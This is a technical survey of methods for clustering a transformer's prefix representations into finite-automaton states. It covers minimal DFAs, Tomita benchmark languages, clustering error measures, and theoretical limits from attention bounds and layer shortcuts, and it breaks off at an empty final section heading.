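# Clustering transformer prefix representations into automaton states

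## Automaton states and the vectors a transformer computes for prefixes

A transformer, the kind of neural network that underlies current language models, takes in a sequence of symbols and computes a vector of numbers at every position in every layer. A finite automaton is a far simpler device that reads a sequence one symbol at a time and stores only which of finitely many states it has reached. Some transformers learn to do an automaton's job, such as telling whether a string of 0s and 1s obeys a simple rule. Several research groups have asked whether such a network then contains something like the automaton's states. The basic method is to collect the vectors that the network computes for many prefixes (a prefix is the part of a string read so far), group vectors that lie close together, and check whether the groups and the steps between them match the automaton. Simple formal languages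 suit this purpose because the language alone determines the right set of states, which is not true of English.

### Regular languages and minimal automata

An alphabet Σ is a finite set of symbols, and Σ* is the set of all finite strings over it, including the empty string ε. A language is any subset of Σ*. A deterministic finite automaton, or DFA, consists of a finite set of states Q, a starting state in Q, a set F ⊆ Q of accepting states, and a transition function δ: Q × Σ → Q, which gives one next state for each state and symbol. The DFA accepts a string if reading it from the starting state ends in a state in F. A language is regular if some DFA accepts exactly its strings.

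The binary strings that never contain 000 form the fourth of seven small languages that Tomita introduced in 1982 and that have since become a standard benchmark. An automaton for this language must track how many zeros end the prefix and whether 000 has already occurred. Four states are enough. States q₀, q₁ and q₂ represent zero, one and two trailing zeros, and g is the garbage state, a rejecting state that no continuation can leave. A 1 leads from q₀, q₁ or q₂ back to q₀. A 0 leads from q₀ to q₁, from q₁ to q₂ and from q₂ to g. The automaton starts in q₀ and accepts in every state except g.

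Could a cleverer automaton manage with three? John Myhill and Anil Nerode settled the general question in 1957. Call two strings x and y equivalent for a language L if no continuation tells them apart:

x ≡ y if and only if, for every z in Σ*, xz ∈ L ⇔ yz ∈ L.

By the Myhill–Nerode theorem, L is regular exactly when this relation has finitely many equivalence classes. The minimal DFA, the DFA with the fewest states for L, then has one state for each class and is unique up to the naming of its states. The class of ε is the starting state, the symbol a leads from the class of x to the class of xa, and a class is an accepting state if its strings belong to L.

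In the example, the continuation 00 separates q₀ from q₁, because 1 followed by 00 is still in the language and 10 followed by 00 is not. A single 0 separates q₂ from both q₀ and q₁, and the empty continuation separates the garbage state from the other three. No continuation separates two prefixes in the same state, so there are four classes, and no DFA for this language has fewer than four states.

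The separating continuation can be much longer than this. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, describe a Connect Four variant in which play continues until the board is full. Any column with space is a legal move, so very different boards allow the same next moves. If each column can hold 1,000 discs, a model that picks columns uniformly at random makes a valid move in more than 99% of states, even though it encodes nothing about the board. Correct next symbols are therefore weak evidence that a network separates the states.

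A Moore machine generalises the DFA by replacing accepting states with a function γ: Q → Γ, which gives every state an output label from a finite set Γ. A DFA is the special case with Γ = {accept, reject}. A Moore machine maps a string to a sequence of labels, and Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Finite State Machines from Transformers*, point out that this makes it closer to a transformer, which also maps sequences to sequences.

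### One vector for each prefix

Each layer of a transformer has two blocks. The attention block brings in information from other positions as a weighted average of their vectors, and the MLP block, a small feedforward network, processes each position separately. Both add their output to a running vector at each position, called the residual stream.

In a causally masked transformer, attention at position i covers only positions 1 to i. (The survey *What Formal Languages Can Transformers Express?* (2023) also lists a strict variant that excludes position i, but *Characterizing the Expressivity of Fixed-Precision Transformer Language Models* (2025) notes that most models in common use include it.) Masking applies in every layer, so the vector at position i never depends on later symbols and represents the prefix that ends there. One pass over a string of n symbols thus yields n prefix representations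 at every layer. Adriaensen and Maene put a special start symbol before each string, which supplies a vector for the empty prefix.

For the string 0100, a single pass of the transformer computes vectors for the prefixes ε, 0, 01, 010 and 0100, which lead to states q₀, q₁, q₀, q₁ and q₂. Each pair of neighbouring prefixes gives one observed transition between clusters. If the vectors for 010 and 0100 fall into clusters A and B, for example, the transition is from A to B on the symbol 0.

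The vector a transformer computes for a prefix need not contain enough information to recover the automaton state. In *On the Ability and Limitations of Transformers to Recognize Formal Languages*, Bhattamishra, Ahuja and Goyal (2020) prove that if a transformer gets information about position only from its mask, it computes the same vector at every position of a string that repeats one symbol. Attention averages identical vectors, so the result is the same whatever the weights are, and the same then holds in the next layer. Without a start symbol, such a model would give 0, 00 and 000 the same vector, although they belong to three different states. Explicit position encodings remove this obstacle.

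An encoder that reads in both directions has no mask, so its vector at the second position of 0100 depends on the two zeros that follow and does not represent the prefix 01. A vector for 01 requires running the encoder on 01 alone, and covering every prefix of a string of n symbols takes n + 1 runs, including one for the empty prefix. Zhang, Wei and Sun (2024), in *Automata Extraction from Transformers*, use encoders of this type, modelled on BERT. They take the last-layer vector at a classification token placed before the string, rather than the vector at the last symbol. They concede that there is no real transition between the vectors of successive prefixes, and call the state transitions a simulation. Masked models are now more common in this field, according to *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (2025).

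A recurrent network computes each new vector from the previous vector and the current symbol. Liu, Ash and colleagues (2022), in *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata*, write this rule as hₜ = g(hₜ₋₁, uₜ), where uₜ encodes the t-th symbol and hₜ is the vector after reading it. An automaton's rule has the same form, qₜ = δ(qₜ₋₁, σₜ), where σₜ is the t-th symbol and qₜ is the state after reading it. A recurrent network with fixed weights is, in effect, an automaton with infinitely many states. If two prefixes give it exactly the same vector, its later vectors and outputs will also match whenever the same continuation follows both.

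In a masked transformer, two prefixes with identical top-layer vectors may have different vectors after the same next symbol, because the attention blocks also draw on the lower-layer vectors at all earlier positions. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (2026) shows that, under finite precision and a fixed left-to-right order of evaluation, each attention head has a finite state. This state is a collection of running totals that the head updates as the prefix grows and that determines all its later behaviour. A clustering study of a masked transformer collects the vector at the last position, not these totals.

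### Three training tasks

The outputs a network is trained to produce affect which states it needs to distinguish. Adriaensen and Maene observe that the common training tasks all amount to imitating Moore machines that have the same states and transitions and differ only in their labels.

In state prediction, the network outputs the automaton's state at every position. Liu and colleagues use this task and call it simulation. In membership prediction, the network outputs only whether the string read so far is in the language. Merrill and Tsilivis (2022) train recurrent networks on this task in *Extracting Finite Automata from RNNs Using State Merging*, with a label for every prefix, including the empty one, whereas Zhang and colleagues' encoders output one label per string. In character prediction, the network outputs the set of valid next symbols, meaning those after which the string can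 still be completed to one in the language. The set includes an end marker if the string read so far is already in the language.

For the language without 000, the labels are as follows.

| State | Example prefixes | State prediction | Membership prediction | Character prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| q₀ | ε, 1, 001 | q₀ | accept | 0, 1, end |
| q₁ | 0, 10 | q₁ | accept | 0, 1, end |
| q₂ | 00, 100 | q₂ | accept | 1, end |
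| g | 000, 0001 | g | reject | none |

State prediction uses a separate label for each of the four states, while character prediction uses three labels and membership prediction uses two. A network trained on membership must still distinguish q₀ from q₂ somehow, or it will get later labels wrong. But a transformer can attend to the earlier symbols again at each new position, so its last layer may drop differences between states that do not affect the current label.

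Bhattamishra and colleagues, who took the character prediction task from work on recurrent networks, train only on strings in the language. No prefix of such a string is ever in the garbage state, so the bottom row of the table never occurs in their training data. A model can also score well without getting that row right, because it only has to mark one symbol as invalid to reject a string, and its outputs after that symbol don't matter.

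### The test languages

The studies use a small set of languages, most of them over the alphabet {0, 1}. The table below counts the states in each language's complete minimal DFA, including the garbage state. Some papers leave the garbage state out of their counts. For example, Merrill and Tsilivis count two states for the repetitions of ab, plus an "undefined" state for errors. The last column gives the number of different labels under character prediction. Membership prediction has two labels for every language listed.

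| Language | Strings it contains | States | Character labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ones (also Tomita 1) | only 1s | 2 | 2 |
| First | those that begin with 1 | 3 | 3 |
| Parity | an odd number of 1s (in some papers, an even number) | 2 | 2 |
| Modulo length, C_q (q ≥ 2) | only 0s, with a length divisible by q | q | 2 |
| Bounded Dyck, D_n | balanced brackets nested at most n deep, with 0 to open and 1 to close | n + 2 | 3 if n = 1, otherwise 4 |
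| Gridworld, Grid_n | none specified: the symbols mean one step left or right on a line of n positions, and a step past either end has no effect | n | not applicable |
| Tomita 2 | repetitions of 10 | 3 | 3 |
| Tomita 3 | after an odd run of 1s, only even runs of 0s | 5 | 3 |
| Tomita 4 | no 000 | 4 | 3 |
| Tomita 5 | an even number of 0s and an even number of 1s | 4 | 2 |
| Tomita 6 | number of 0s minus number of 1s divisible by 3 | 3 | 2 |
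| Tomita 7 | 0s, then 1s, then 0s, then 1s, any of these runs possibly empty | 5 | 3 |

Gridworld differs from the others because Liu and colleagues define it as a semiautomaton, which has states and transitions but no accepting states. Its natural task is therefore state prediction.

Transformers do not learn all of the Tomita languages equally well, and we can learn little about transformers from failing to find an automaton in a network that never learned the language. Bhattamishra and colleagues trained models of up to four layers on character prediction and counted a string as correct only if the output was right at every position. On Tomita 1, 2, 4 and 7, the models scored 100% at the lengths used in training and at least 92.4% on longer strings. On Tomita 5, which requires tracking two parities at once, they scored 29.3% at training lengths and 0% on longer strings. LSTMs, a common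 type of recurrent network, scored 100% on all seven languages, both at training lengths and on longer strings.

### What the evidence has to settle

A transformer with L layers has L + 1 residual stream vectors for each prefix, counting the one before the first layer. Even if the transformer has learned its language, the automaton states may be clearly separated at one layer and thoroughly mixed at the next, so the first step is to find which layer's vectors separate them.

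The clusters may be too coarse to separate the automaton's states, whichever vectors are clustered. A model trained to predict membership could place q₀, q₁ and q₂ in a single cluster at the last layer and still predict every label correctly. This leaves open how often trained models merge states in this way, and whether the merged states can be predicted from the training task.

The clusters may also be too fine, splitting one state into several clusters, perhaps very many. The prefixes 1 and 00101 both end in q₀, but they differ in length and in almost everything else, and training only requires their outputs to agree, not their vectors to be close.

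Finally, transformers can be compared with recurrent networks. *Extracting Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks Using Queries and Counterexamples* (Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav, 2017) recounts that researchers were already clustering the hidden states of recurrent networks in the 1990s. If recurrent networks trained on the same languages show the same merging and splitting, the transformer's lack of a recurrent state is probably not the cause.

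## The clustering procedure and its two kinds of error

Most attempts to extract an automaton from a network's vectors follow a procedure that Giles and colleagues devised for recurrent networks in the early 1990s. Clustering can introduce two kinds of error, by merging several states into one cluster or by splitting one state across several. Merging is usually the worse error, because the last step of the procedure undoes many splits but can never undo a merge.

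### From vectors to an automaton

For a causally masked transformer trained on membership prediction, the steps are these.

1. Sample strings over the alphabet and list their prefixes, including the empty one.
2. Choose a layer, run the transformer on each string, and keep the vector at the last position of every prefix.
3. Standardise the vectors: in each coordinate, subtract the mean and divide by the standard deviation.
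4. Group the vectors into clusters, which become the states of the automaton.
5. Take the cluster that contains the empty prefix as the starting state.
6. Mark a cluster as accepting if the network accepts most of its prefixes.
7. For each cluster A and symbol a, take every sampled prefix x in A, find the cluster of its extension xa, and draw the transition on a to the most common of these clusters.
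8. Check determinism by counting the extensions that fell outside the most common cluster.
9. Remove the states that no string reaches, and minimise the automaton by joining any two states that no continuation tells apart.

Merrill and Tsilivis use a short version of this procedure as a baseline for recurrent networks. They apply k-means with k = 20 to the vectors of all prefixes, take the cluster of the start-of-string symbol as the starting state, and choose labels and transitions by majority vote. They modelled the baseline on *An Empirical Evaluation of Rule Extraction from Recurrent Neural Networks* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2017), which also keeps only the most frequent transition for each cluster and symbol and then minimises the automaton. For a network with more than two output labels, only step 6 changes. Each cluster takes its most common label, and the result is a Moore machine.

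Uniform sampling gives an unbalanced set of prefixes, because 79% of random 20-symbol strings contain 000 and so end in the garbage state. Merrill and Tsilivis therefore draw about half their strings from the language. Adriaensen and Maene (2024), in *Extracting Moore Machines from Transformers using Queries and Counterexamples*, steer sampling towards less-visited states. In state q they append a 0 with probability c(δ(q,1)) / (c(δ(q,0)) + c(δ(q,1))), where c counts the visits to a state so far. A causally masked transformer computes the same vector each time a prefix occurs, so repeated prefixes add votes in step 7 without adding evidence.

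Adriaensen and Maene use the activations just before the final linear map to the outputs, reasoning that a recurrent network's state vector is in the same place. By that point, however, the transformer may already have merged states that share an output.

The labels in step 6 should come from the network's own outputs. If they come from the language, the automaton contains correct labels that may differ from the network's outputs.

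Transitions can also come from a breadth-first search, which takes one prefix per cluster, extends it by each symbol and continues from any new cluster it reaches. Marzouk (2020) points out in *On Computability, Learnability and Extractability of Finite State Machines* that this never produces a conflict, because the search stops at clusters it has already visited. But the conflicts are still there, and each transition depends on one arbitrary prefix. Voting over many prefixes at least makes the conflicts visible. Another option is to fit the clusters on some sequences and count transitions on others, as X (2026) does in *Markovian Circuit Tracing*.

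### How many clusters

k-means starts from k centres, assigns every vector to the nearest one, moves each centre to the mean of its vectors, and repeats until the assignments settle. It tries to make the total squared distance between vectors and centres small. A coordinate with a large spread can dominate that total, which is the reason for step 3.

Setting k to the number of states in the minimal DFA is risky because two centres inside one large, spread-out group can reduce the total squared distance more than two centres that separate a pair of small neighbouring groups. In the language without 000, q₀ contains 15 of the 31 prefixes of up to four symbols, while q₂ and g contain four each. With k = 4, k-means might well split q₀ and merge q₂ with a neighbouring state.

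A network that has learned the language perfectly also need not have one group of vectors per state. In *On the Relationship Between RNN Hidden State Vectors and Semantic Ground Truth*, Muškardin, Tappler and colleagues (2023) describe a way to build a recurrent network from an automaton by hand. The network's vectors form one dense group for each combination of state and symbol. Muškardin and colleagues therefore tried k from n − 1 to 8n, where n is the number of states, and the k-means clusters had little mixing of states only when k was about 4n or higher.

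Marzouk's general rule is to choose a generous k and then minimise the automaton. Merrill and Tsilivis's k = 20 fits this rule, since the Tomita languages need only a handful of states, and they found that their results were not particularly sensitive to the value. Wang and colleagues compared values of k using the silhouette coefficient, which compares a vector's distance to its own cluster with its distance to the next nearest cluster. Clusters were poor and unstable for k below 6, and beyond that the coefficient hardly changed. Their explanation is that the large clusters by then correspond to the states and the extra ones contain outliers, which minimisation removes.

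Cohen, Caciularu and colleagues (2017), in *Inducing Regular Grammars Using Recurrent Neural Networks*, instead look for the smallest adequate k. For each value, they build the automaton and compare its classifications with the network's on a validation set, stopping at the first k with more than 99% agreement. This requires no knowledge of the true automaton, but it depends heavily on the validation strings. If all of them belong to the language, an automaton that accepts every string passes at k = 1. Cohen and colleagues generate equal shares of strings inside and outside the language, which rules this out.

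Other methods replace k with a different setting. Hierarchical clustering repeatedly joins the nearest groups until it reaches a stopping point chosen by the user. Merrill and Tsilivis's main method is similar. It starts with one state per prefix and merges two states if their labels agree and the cosine similarity of their vectors exceeds 1 − κ. This threshold matters as much as k does. On Tomita 2, setting κ = 0.5 merged so many states that the resulting machine accepted only the empty string. Density-based methods such as DBSCAN find regions where each vector has enough neighbours within a given radius, so the clusters can have any shape. In *Neural Induction of Finite-State Transducers*, Ginn, Palmer and Hulden (2026) tried DBSCAN and the related method OPTICS on recurrent networks and saw no clear benefit over k-means.

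Partition refinement starts with few regions and splits one whenever its prefixes are found to behave differently, so the number of regions isn't fixed in advance. Adriaensen and Maene use it on transformers. Ginn and colleagues combine k-means with partition refinement. They run k-means first, and if a cluster has two destinations for the same symbol, each with more than a set number of votes, they fit a linear or kernel classifier to the conflicting vectors and split the cluster along the classifier's boundary.

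### Measuring merged and split states

With a known automaton, one can label each sampled prefix with its true state q and its cluster A. Let n(q, A) be the number of prefixes with both labels and N the total number of prefixes. Purity is the share of prefixes that belong to the most common state in their cluster:

purity = (1/N) · Σ_A max_q n(q, A).

Merging lowers purity and splitting does not. Rosenberg and Hirschberg (2007), in *V-Measure*, note that purity tends to rise with the number of clusters, and it reaches 1 when every prefix has a cluster to itself. They propose a pair of measures instead. Write S for the state of a randomly chosen sampled prefix, K for its cluster, and H for entropy, the average uncertainty in bits. Then

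homogeneity = 1 − H(S | K) / H(S),

completeness = 1 − H(K | S) / H(K),

and either measure equals 1 by definition if its denominator is zero. Homogeneity is 1 if the cluster always determines the state, so it detects merging. Completeness is 1 if the state always determines the cluster, so it detects splitting. Putting all prefixes in one cluster gives perfect completeness and no homogeneity, while one cluster per prefix does the reverse for homogeneity and scores badly on completeness.

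Muškardin and colleagues measure merging by ambiguity, the entropy of the states within a cluster, scaled to lie between 0 and 1 and averaged over clusters with or without weighting by size. They deliberately leave splitting out of the score, because a clustering with a few surplus clusters and no mixing is more useful than one with fewer clusters and mixed states. Low ambiguity can therefore be trivial, because very small clusters can hardly mix states. In some of their runs, the mean-shift algorithm produced up to 1,500 clusters from about 2,500 vectors.

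The share of transitions that violate determinism comes from step 8. If m(A, a, B) is the number of sampled extensions by symbol a that lead from cluster A to cluster B, and M is the number of all extensions, then

violations = 1 − (1/M) · Σ_(A,a) max_B m(A, a, B).

This is the only one of these measures that does not require the true states, so it can be used where they are unknown. Wang and colleagues interpret violations as a sign that k is too small. In that case, two states that lead to different next states on the same symbol share a cluster, which makes the network look non-deterministic when it isn't. This interpretation is less certain for a transformer, because the next vector also depends on the vectors at earlier positions. Splits also cause violations, as the examples below show.

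The finished automaton's behaviour, which these measures do not cover, can be judged by two further standards. Agreement with the network is the share of strings on which the automaton and the network give the same output. Agreement with the target is the share on which the automaton's output is correct for the target language. A stricter test of the latter is whether the minimised automaton equals the language's minimal DFA. The two standards give different results whenever the network has learned something other than the target language.

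In an extreme case, Wang and colleagues trained recurrent networks on strings of 3 to 15 symbols. After 40 epochs, their network for the language of strings that don't contain 000 classified every test string in that range correctly. On random strings of 200 symbols it got under 1% right, while the automaton extracted from it got all of them right and so disagreed with the network on more than 99% of them. Even the perfect score is weak evidence that the automaton is correct, because only about 6 in 100 million strings of that length avoid 000, and a machine that rejected everything would do just as well. The extracted automaton for this language also differed from the target, with five states rather than four. The extra state enforced the minimum length of the training strings, so in this respect the automaton probably described the network accurately.

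### Three accepting states in one cluster

Suppose a network perfectly recognises the language of binary strings without 000, but at the chosen layer q₀, q₁ and q₂ fall into one cluster, A, and the garbage state falls into another, G. Of the 16 strings of length 4, 13 avoid 000. Seven of these end in 1, four end in a single 0, and two, 0100 and 1100, end in exactly two zeros. Appending a 0 sends only the last two to G and keeps the other 11 in A, so the vote on where a 0 leads from A is 11 for A and 2 for G. Appending a 1 keeps all 13 in A.

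The automaton therefore starts in A and never leaves it. Step 9 removes G because it is unreachable. This leaves only A, which is an accepting state, so the automaton accepts every string.

More data would not change the outcome. At any given length, at most a quarter of the accepted prefixes go to the garbage state on a further 0, and the share settles near 16% as the length grows. Balanced sampling wouldn't help either, because two thirds of the votes would still go to A if q₀, q₁ and q₂ contributed equally. Agreement with the language falls from 81% at length 4 to 49% at length 10 and 21% at length 20. Merrill and Tsilivis's k-means baseline also produced a one-state machine, on Tomita 7, with about 57% accuracy.

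The minority votes contain the information needed to repair the clustering by partition refinement. Suppose we split A according to where a 0 leads. The prefixes that go to G are exactly those in q₂, so q₂ gets its own cluster. A 0 now leads to different clusters from the two states left in A, because it takes q₁ to q₂ and q₀ to q₁, which is still in A. A second split separates q₀ from q₁ and recovers all four states.

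Splitting a merged cluster means drawing a boundary in activation space, so it works only if the vectors differ. If k-means merged three groups that are distinct in the network, a larger k or a well-placed boundary will separate them. If the network gives the prefixes 1, 10 and 100 the same vector at the clustered layer, no clustering of that layer can separate them, and separating them requires another layer. The merged cluster alone does not show which of these happened.

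### One state in several clusters

Now suppose the clusters match the states exactly, except that q₀ is split into two clusters, E for its prefixes of even length (including the empty prefix) and O for those of odd length. Such a split is plausible in a transformer with position encodings, which put information about length into the vectors.

Both pieces, E and O, are accepting and lead to q₁ on a 0. On a 1, each leads to the other. No continuation distinguishes them, so minimisation merges them and returns the correct four-state automaton.

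Yet there are determinism violations, because a 1 leads from q₁ to O after a prefix of even length and to E after one of odd length, and the same holds for q₂. The vote keeps only one of the two transitions, and it makes no difference which, because O and E are equivalent. The table compares the two errors on the 31 prefixes of up to four symbols, each counted once and extended by both symbols.

| | q₀, q₁ and q₂ merged | q₀ split by length |
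|---|---|---|
| Clusters | 2 | 5 |
| Purity | 0.61 | 1 |
| Homogeneity | 0.31 | 1 |
| Completeness | 1 | 0.80 |
| Extensions that violate determinism | 4 of 62 | 4 of 62 |
| States after minimisation | 1 | 4 |
| Agreement with the language at length 20 | 21% | 100% |

The share of violations is about 6% in both columns, although one automaton is perfect and the other worthless. A low share therefore doesn't prove that the clusters are good, and a violation is a reason to check whether the competing destinations behave differently.

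Real clusterings give some support for tolerating splits. Muškardin and colleagues extracted automata from recurrent networks in which no cluster mixed different states. These automata had more states than necessary, but minimising them gave the correct ones.

### When a split does harm

Minimisation only joins pieces whose transitions are correct, and very few votes determine the transitions of a very small cluster. This often does not matter, because a majority vote rarely leads into a small cluster, and step 9 then removes it. The starting state is an exception, since every string passes through it.

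The empty prefix may have its own cluster, as it always does in Cohen and colleagues' version, which keeps the initial state outside the clusters. Its transition on a 0 then depends only on the vector for the prefix 0, however many strings are sampled. If that vector falls into q₂'s cluster, the automaton moves to q₂ after one zero and to the garbage state after two. It then wrongly rejects every string in the language that begins with 00, even though 30 of the 31 short prefixes are in the right cluster, a purity of 0.97. If the empty prefix had shared a cluster with the other 14 prefixes in q₀, their votes would have corrected the mistake.

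Splitting also spreads the same sample over more combinations of cluster and symbol, some of which may never occur in it. In Merrill and Tsilivis's definition of a DFA, a missing transition leads to an error state, so the automaton rejects any string that needs it. Ginn and colleagues, whose transducers produce no output in such a case, added artificial strings to cover more transitions. Without these strings, accuracy on their word-inflection and pronunciation data dropped by up to 8 percentage points. With a transformer, one can fill such gaps directly by running the network on each sampled prefix followed by the missing symbol, but the new vector may lie far from every existing cluster.

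The worst splits produce clusters that never recur. If every state has a separate cluster at every length, the 31 short prefixes form 14 clusters, all pure. Every transition leads from one length to the next, so the automaton has no loop through an accepting state, and the clusters for length 4 have no outgoing transitions. Minimisation does not fix this, because the copy of q₀ at length 1 accepts some three-symbol continuations and the copy at length 3 accepts none, so they are different states. After minimisation, ten states remain and the machine still rejects every string of more than four symbols.

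Merrill and Tsilivis's starting point, the prefix tree with one state for each prefix, is the extreme case of this. It reproduces all the labels in the sample but accepts no string in the language from outside the sample. To get loops, some cluster must contain prefixes of different lengths. Assigning the vectors of five-symbol prefixes to the nearest existing clusters would close the loops correctly if each vector went to one of the clusters for its own state. This depends on how strongly length, compared with state, determines the distances between the transformer's vectors.

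## What theory predicts about separate clusters

The distances between a transformer's vectors depend on both its training and its architecture. Some predictions follow from the architecture alone, and several of them do not hold for recurrent networks.

### What the last layer has to separate

In a recurrent network, two prefixes with the same vector produce the same outputs after every continuation. If the network has learned its language perfectly, prefixes in different states must therefore have different vectors, whatever the training task. The vectors may still be close together, because later steps can amplify a small difference.

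This reasoning fails for a transformer's last layer. *Theoretical Limitations of Self-Attention in Neural Sequence Models* (Hahn, 2019) defines each vector in layer k using only vectors in layer k − 1. A last-layer vector therefore affects only the output at its own position. If two prefixes have the same last-layer vector, their current outputs must agree, but their outputs after one more symbol may differ.

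The last layer therefore has to separate only as many groups as the training task has labels. States with the same label may merge there, but they do not have to. The residual stream carries information up from the lower layers, and the output map can ignore any remaining differences between q₀ and q₁, so fully separate states in the last layer would also be compatible with this argument.

Later positions attend to the layer just below, but they can also draw on every other lower layer at every earlier position, down to the symbol embeddings. So prefixes in different states have to differ somewhere in this collection, but not necessarily in any single layer. Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn (2026), in *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers*, therefore identify a transformer's state with its key–value cache, the stored vectors that later attention draws on.

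A small hand-built network shows how little the last position needs to contain. It recognises the language without 000 in two layers:

1. An attention head in layer 1 weights the current position and the two before it equally, which gives the share of zeros among them. The MLP block sets a flag if all three are zeros.
2. An attention head in layer 2 looks for a flag at any position so far, and the network rejects if there is one.

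This network classifies every string correctly. The prefixes 010, which is in q₁, and 100, which is in q₂, both have three symbols, end in 0 and contain two zeros, and neither contains a flag. Their vectors at the last position are therefore identical in every layer, so no clustering of any layer could separate q₁ from q₂ in this network. After a further 0, the network accepts 0100 and rejects 1000, because their last three symbols differ. Experiments are needed to determine whether training produces such networks.

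### Long prefixes that differ in one symbol

States with different labels can also end up close together. Hahn proves that exchanging one symbol of an n-symbol string, other than the last, changes the final vector at the last position by at most a constant divided by n. The proof makes four assumptions:

- The number of layers and the weights stay the same for all n.
- Attention is soft, meaning that a softmax function gives every position some positive weight.
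- The attention scores that enter the softmax stay between −A and A for some fixed A.
- The MLP blocks are Lipschitz continuous, so they stretch distances by at most a fixed factor.

Under these assumptions, no position can receive an attention weight above e^(2A)/(n − 1). In the first layer, the exchanged symbol affects other positions only through a weight of this size, so their vectors change by O(1/n). In the next layer, the vector at the exchanged position still has a large change, but it receives a small weight. The vectors at the other positions have changes of O(1/n), and averaging does not make these larger. The MLP block multiplies the change by at most a constant. The same argument applies to every later layer.

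Hahn's proof lets every position attend to the whole string. Under a causal mask, early positions average over only a few symbols, so changing one symbol can move their representations more. Repeating the proof with the mask gives a bound of order (log n)^(L−1)/n on the change at the last position, for L layers and a string of length n. This bound still tends to zero as n grows.

The language First, the strings that begin with 1, is a clear case. For any string u, the prefixes 1u and 0u differ in one symbol and are in different states however long u is. Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a two-layer transformer for this language by hand. It classifies a string from the vector at an added classification token, and the only coordinate of this vector that depends on the string is the score

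s = ± ½ · e^c / (e^c + n − 1),

with a plus sign if the first symbol is 1 and a minus sign if it is 0. Here n counts the symbols and the added token, and the constant c > 0 sets how strongly attention favours the first symbol. The network accepts if s is positive, so it is right at every length, but its confidence fades. For c = 1 the formula gives these values:

| Symbols in the string | Distance between 1u and 0u | Probability of "accept" for 1u |
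|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.214 | 0.527 |
| 100 | 0.026 | 0.503 |
| 1,000 | 0.003 | 0.500 |

For clustering, a prefix's distance from other prefixes in the same state matters more. A 1,000-symbol prefix that begins with 1 lies about 39 times as far from a 10-symbol prefix in its own state as from a 1,000-symbol prefix in the other state. Standardising the vectors doesn't help, because it rescales both distances equally. A method that groups nearby vectors would tend to put the long prefixes of both states together, even though a threshold at zero separates them perfectly.

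Trained networks may do worse than the hand-built one, in which the positions after the first contribute exactly zero. Chiang and Cholak consider this unlikely after training from random weights. They describe a one-layer variant without this property. Its score has an extra term proportional to k − n/2, where k is the number of 1s. Once n − 1 reaches e^c, this term can outweigh the first symbol. Long prefixes are then ordered by their share of 1s, which is unrelated to the state. Chiang and Cholak's trained models made errors on strings longer than those in training.

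The string length at which the bound starts to matter depends on A. With A = 5, the factor e^(2A) is about 22,000, so the bound does not constrain attention weights for strings shorter than that. Hahn notes that for any maximum length, some transformer is perfect up to that length. The bound also holds for random weights, so the distance can shrink without training, and an untrained control should show this too.

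Layer normalisation, which rescales each vector to a fixed variance, can restore the distance lost under the bound. It does so at all lengths only without the small constant that implementations add to the variance for numerical stability. Chiang and Cholak also multiply the attention scores by log n, which breaks the assumption of bounded scores. With c = 1, the first symbol keeps about half of the attention at any length, and the two states stay at least 0.5 apart.

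Recurrent networks do not have this limit. Hahn points out that if a recurrent network stores the parity of the 1s read so far, changing one symbol changes its state completely, however long the string is.

### Shortcuts through the layers

The most literal way to imitate an automaton is to use one layer per input symbol. Dhayalkar (2025), in *Neural Networks as Universal Finite-State Machines*, proves that a feedforward network built this way can give every state of the minimal DFA its own vector, for strings up to a fixed length. The network has to get deeper as that length grows, but transformers usually have far fewer layers than their inputs have symbols.

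Liu and colleagues use the term shortcut for a solution whose depth grows more slowly than the length T of the string. They prove that every finite automaton has one with depth O(log T). To build it, they treat each symbol as a function from states to states and compose these functions in pairs, then in pairs of pairs, and so on. In the language without 000, the function for 01 sends q₀ and q₁ to q₀, and sends q₂ and g to g. The function for 00 sends q₀ to q₂ and everything else to g. Composing them gives the function for 0100, which sends the starting state q₀ to q₂.

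After k rounds, the vector at a position encodes the effect of the last 2^k symbols, so seven rounds are enough for 100 symbols. Until the rounds cover the whole prefix, different states can share a vector. For example, after one round the vectors for the prefixes 100 and 000100 both encode the function for 00, although the first prefix leads to q₂ and the second to the garbage state.

Once the rounds cover the whole prefix, the function contains more information than the state. The prefixes ε, 1, 01 and 001 all lead from q₀ to q₀, but each has a different function because it acts differently on the other states. The language has 12 such functions. A layer that encodes them could therefore show 12 clusters for four states, and minimisation would merge those that share a state.

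Liu and colleagues prove that solvable automata have even shallower shortcuts, whose depth does not grow with T. This class includes every automaton except those whose functions contain certain complicated groups, such as the group of all permutations of five objects. Their proof breaks an automaton into modular counters and resettable memory units. For gridworld, two layers are enough if the network can also take maxima over positions.

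A transformer needs only one layer to compute parity. Attention averages over the symbols to get the fraction of 1s, and the MLP block converts this fraction into odd or even. Before the MLP block, prefixes of equal length are ordered by their number of 1s, so a prefix with four 1s is closer to one with five than to one with six, even though four and six belong to the same state. The two states form separate clusters only after the MLP block.

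To test whether transformers can learn shortcuts, Liu and colleagues trained models with 1 to 16 layers to predict the states of 19 automata on strings of 100 symbols. For every automaton, the best of 20 runs reached more than 99% accuracy on new strings of that length. With at most 16 layers, these models could not have used a separate layer for each symbol. Some attention heads in the gridworld models found the nearest boundary, as in the two-layer construction, though Liu and colleagues do not claim that trained networks match their proofs in general. On Parity, accuracy fell for counts of 1s that were rare in training, which suggests that the networks were counting the 1s.

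*The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (Mozer, Siddiqui and Liu, 2026) points out that if a transformer computes each state from the previous state and the new symbol, sₜ = f(sₜ₋₁, xₜ), rather than using a shortcut, then sₜ must lie in a deeper layer than sₜ₋₁. This is because information in a transformer never flows from deeper to shallower layers. Each update moves the state deeper until no layers remain, so no fixed layer would hold the state for all prefixes. Clustering the representations at layer 3, for example, might find the right states for very short prefixes but produce clusters that mix different states for the rest.

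Mozer and colleagues allow for exceptions to the depth argument. They cite a proof that logarithmic depth is enough for regular languages and note that some sequences of updates collapse into a single function that one layer can compute. These exceptions cover the shortcuts of Liu and colleagues, whose experiments suggest that small transformers are unlikely to process regular languages by updating a state step by step. The depth argument is more relevant to language models that must track a changing situation without a learned shortcut. For small models, it still suggests testing whether the layer that separates the states depends on prefix length.

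### Which automata a transformer can realise

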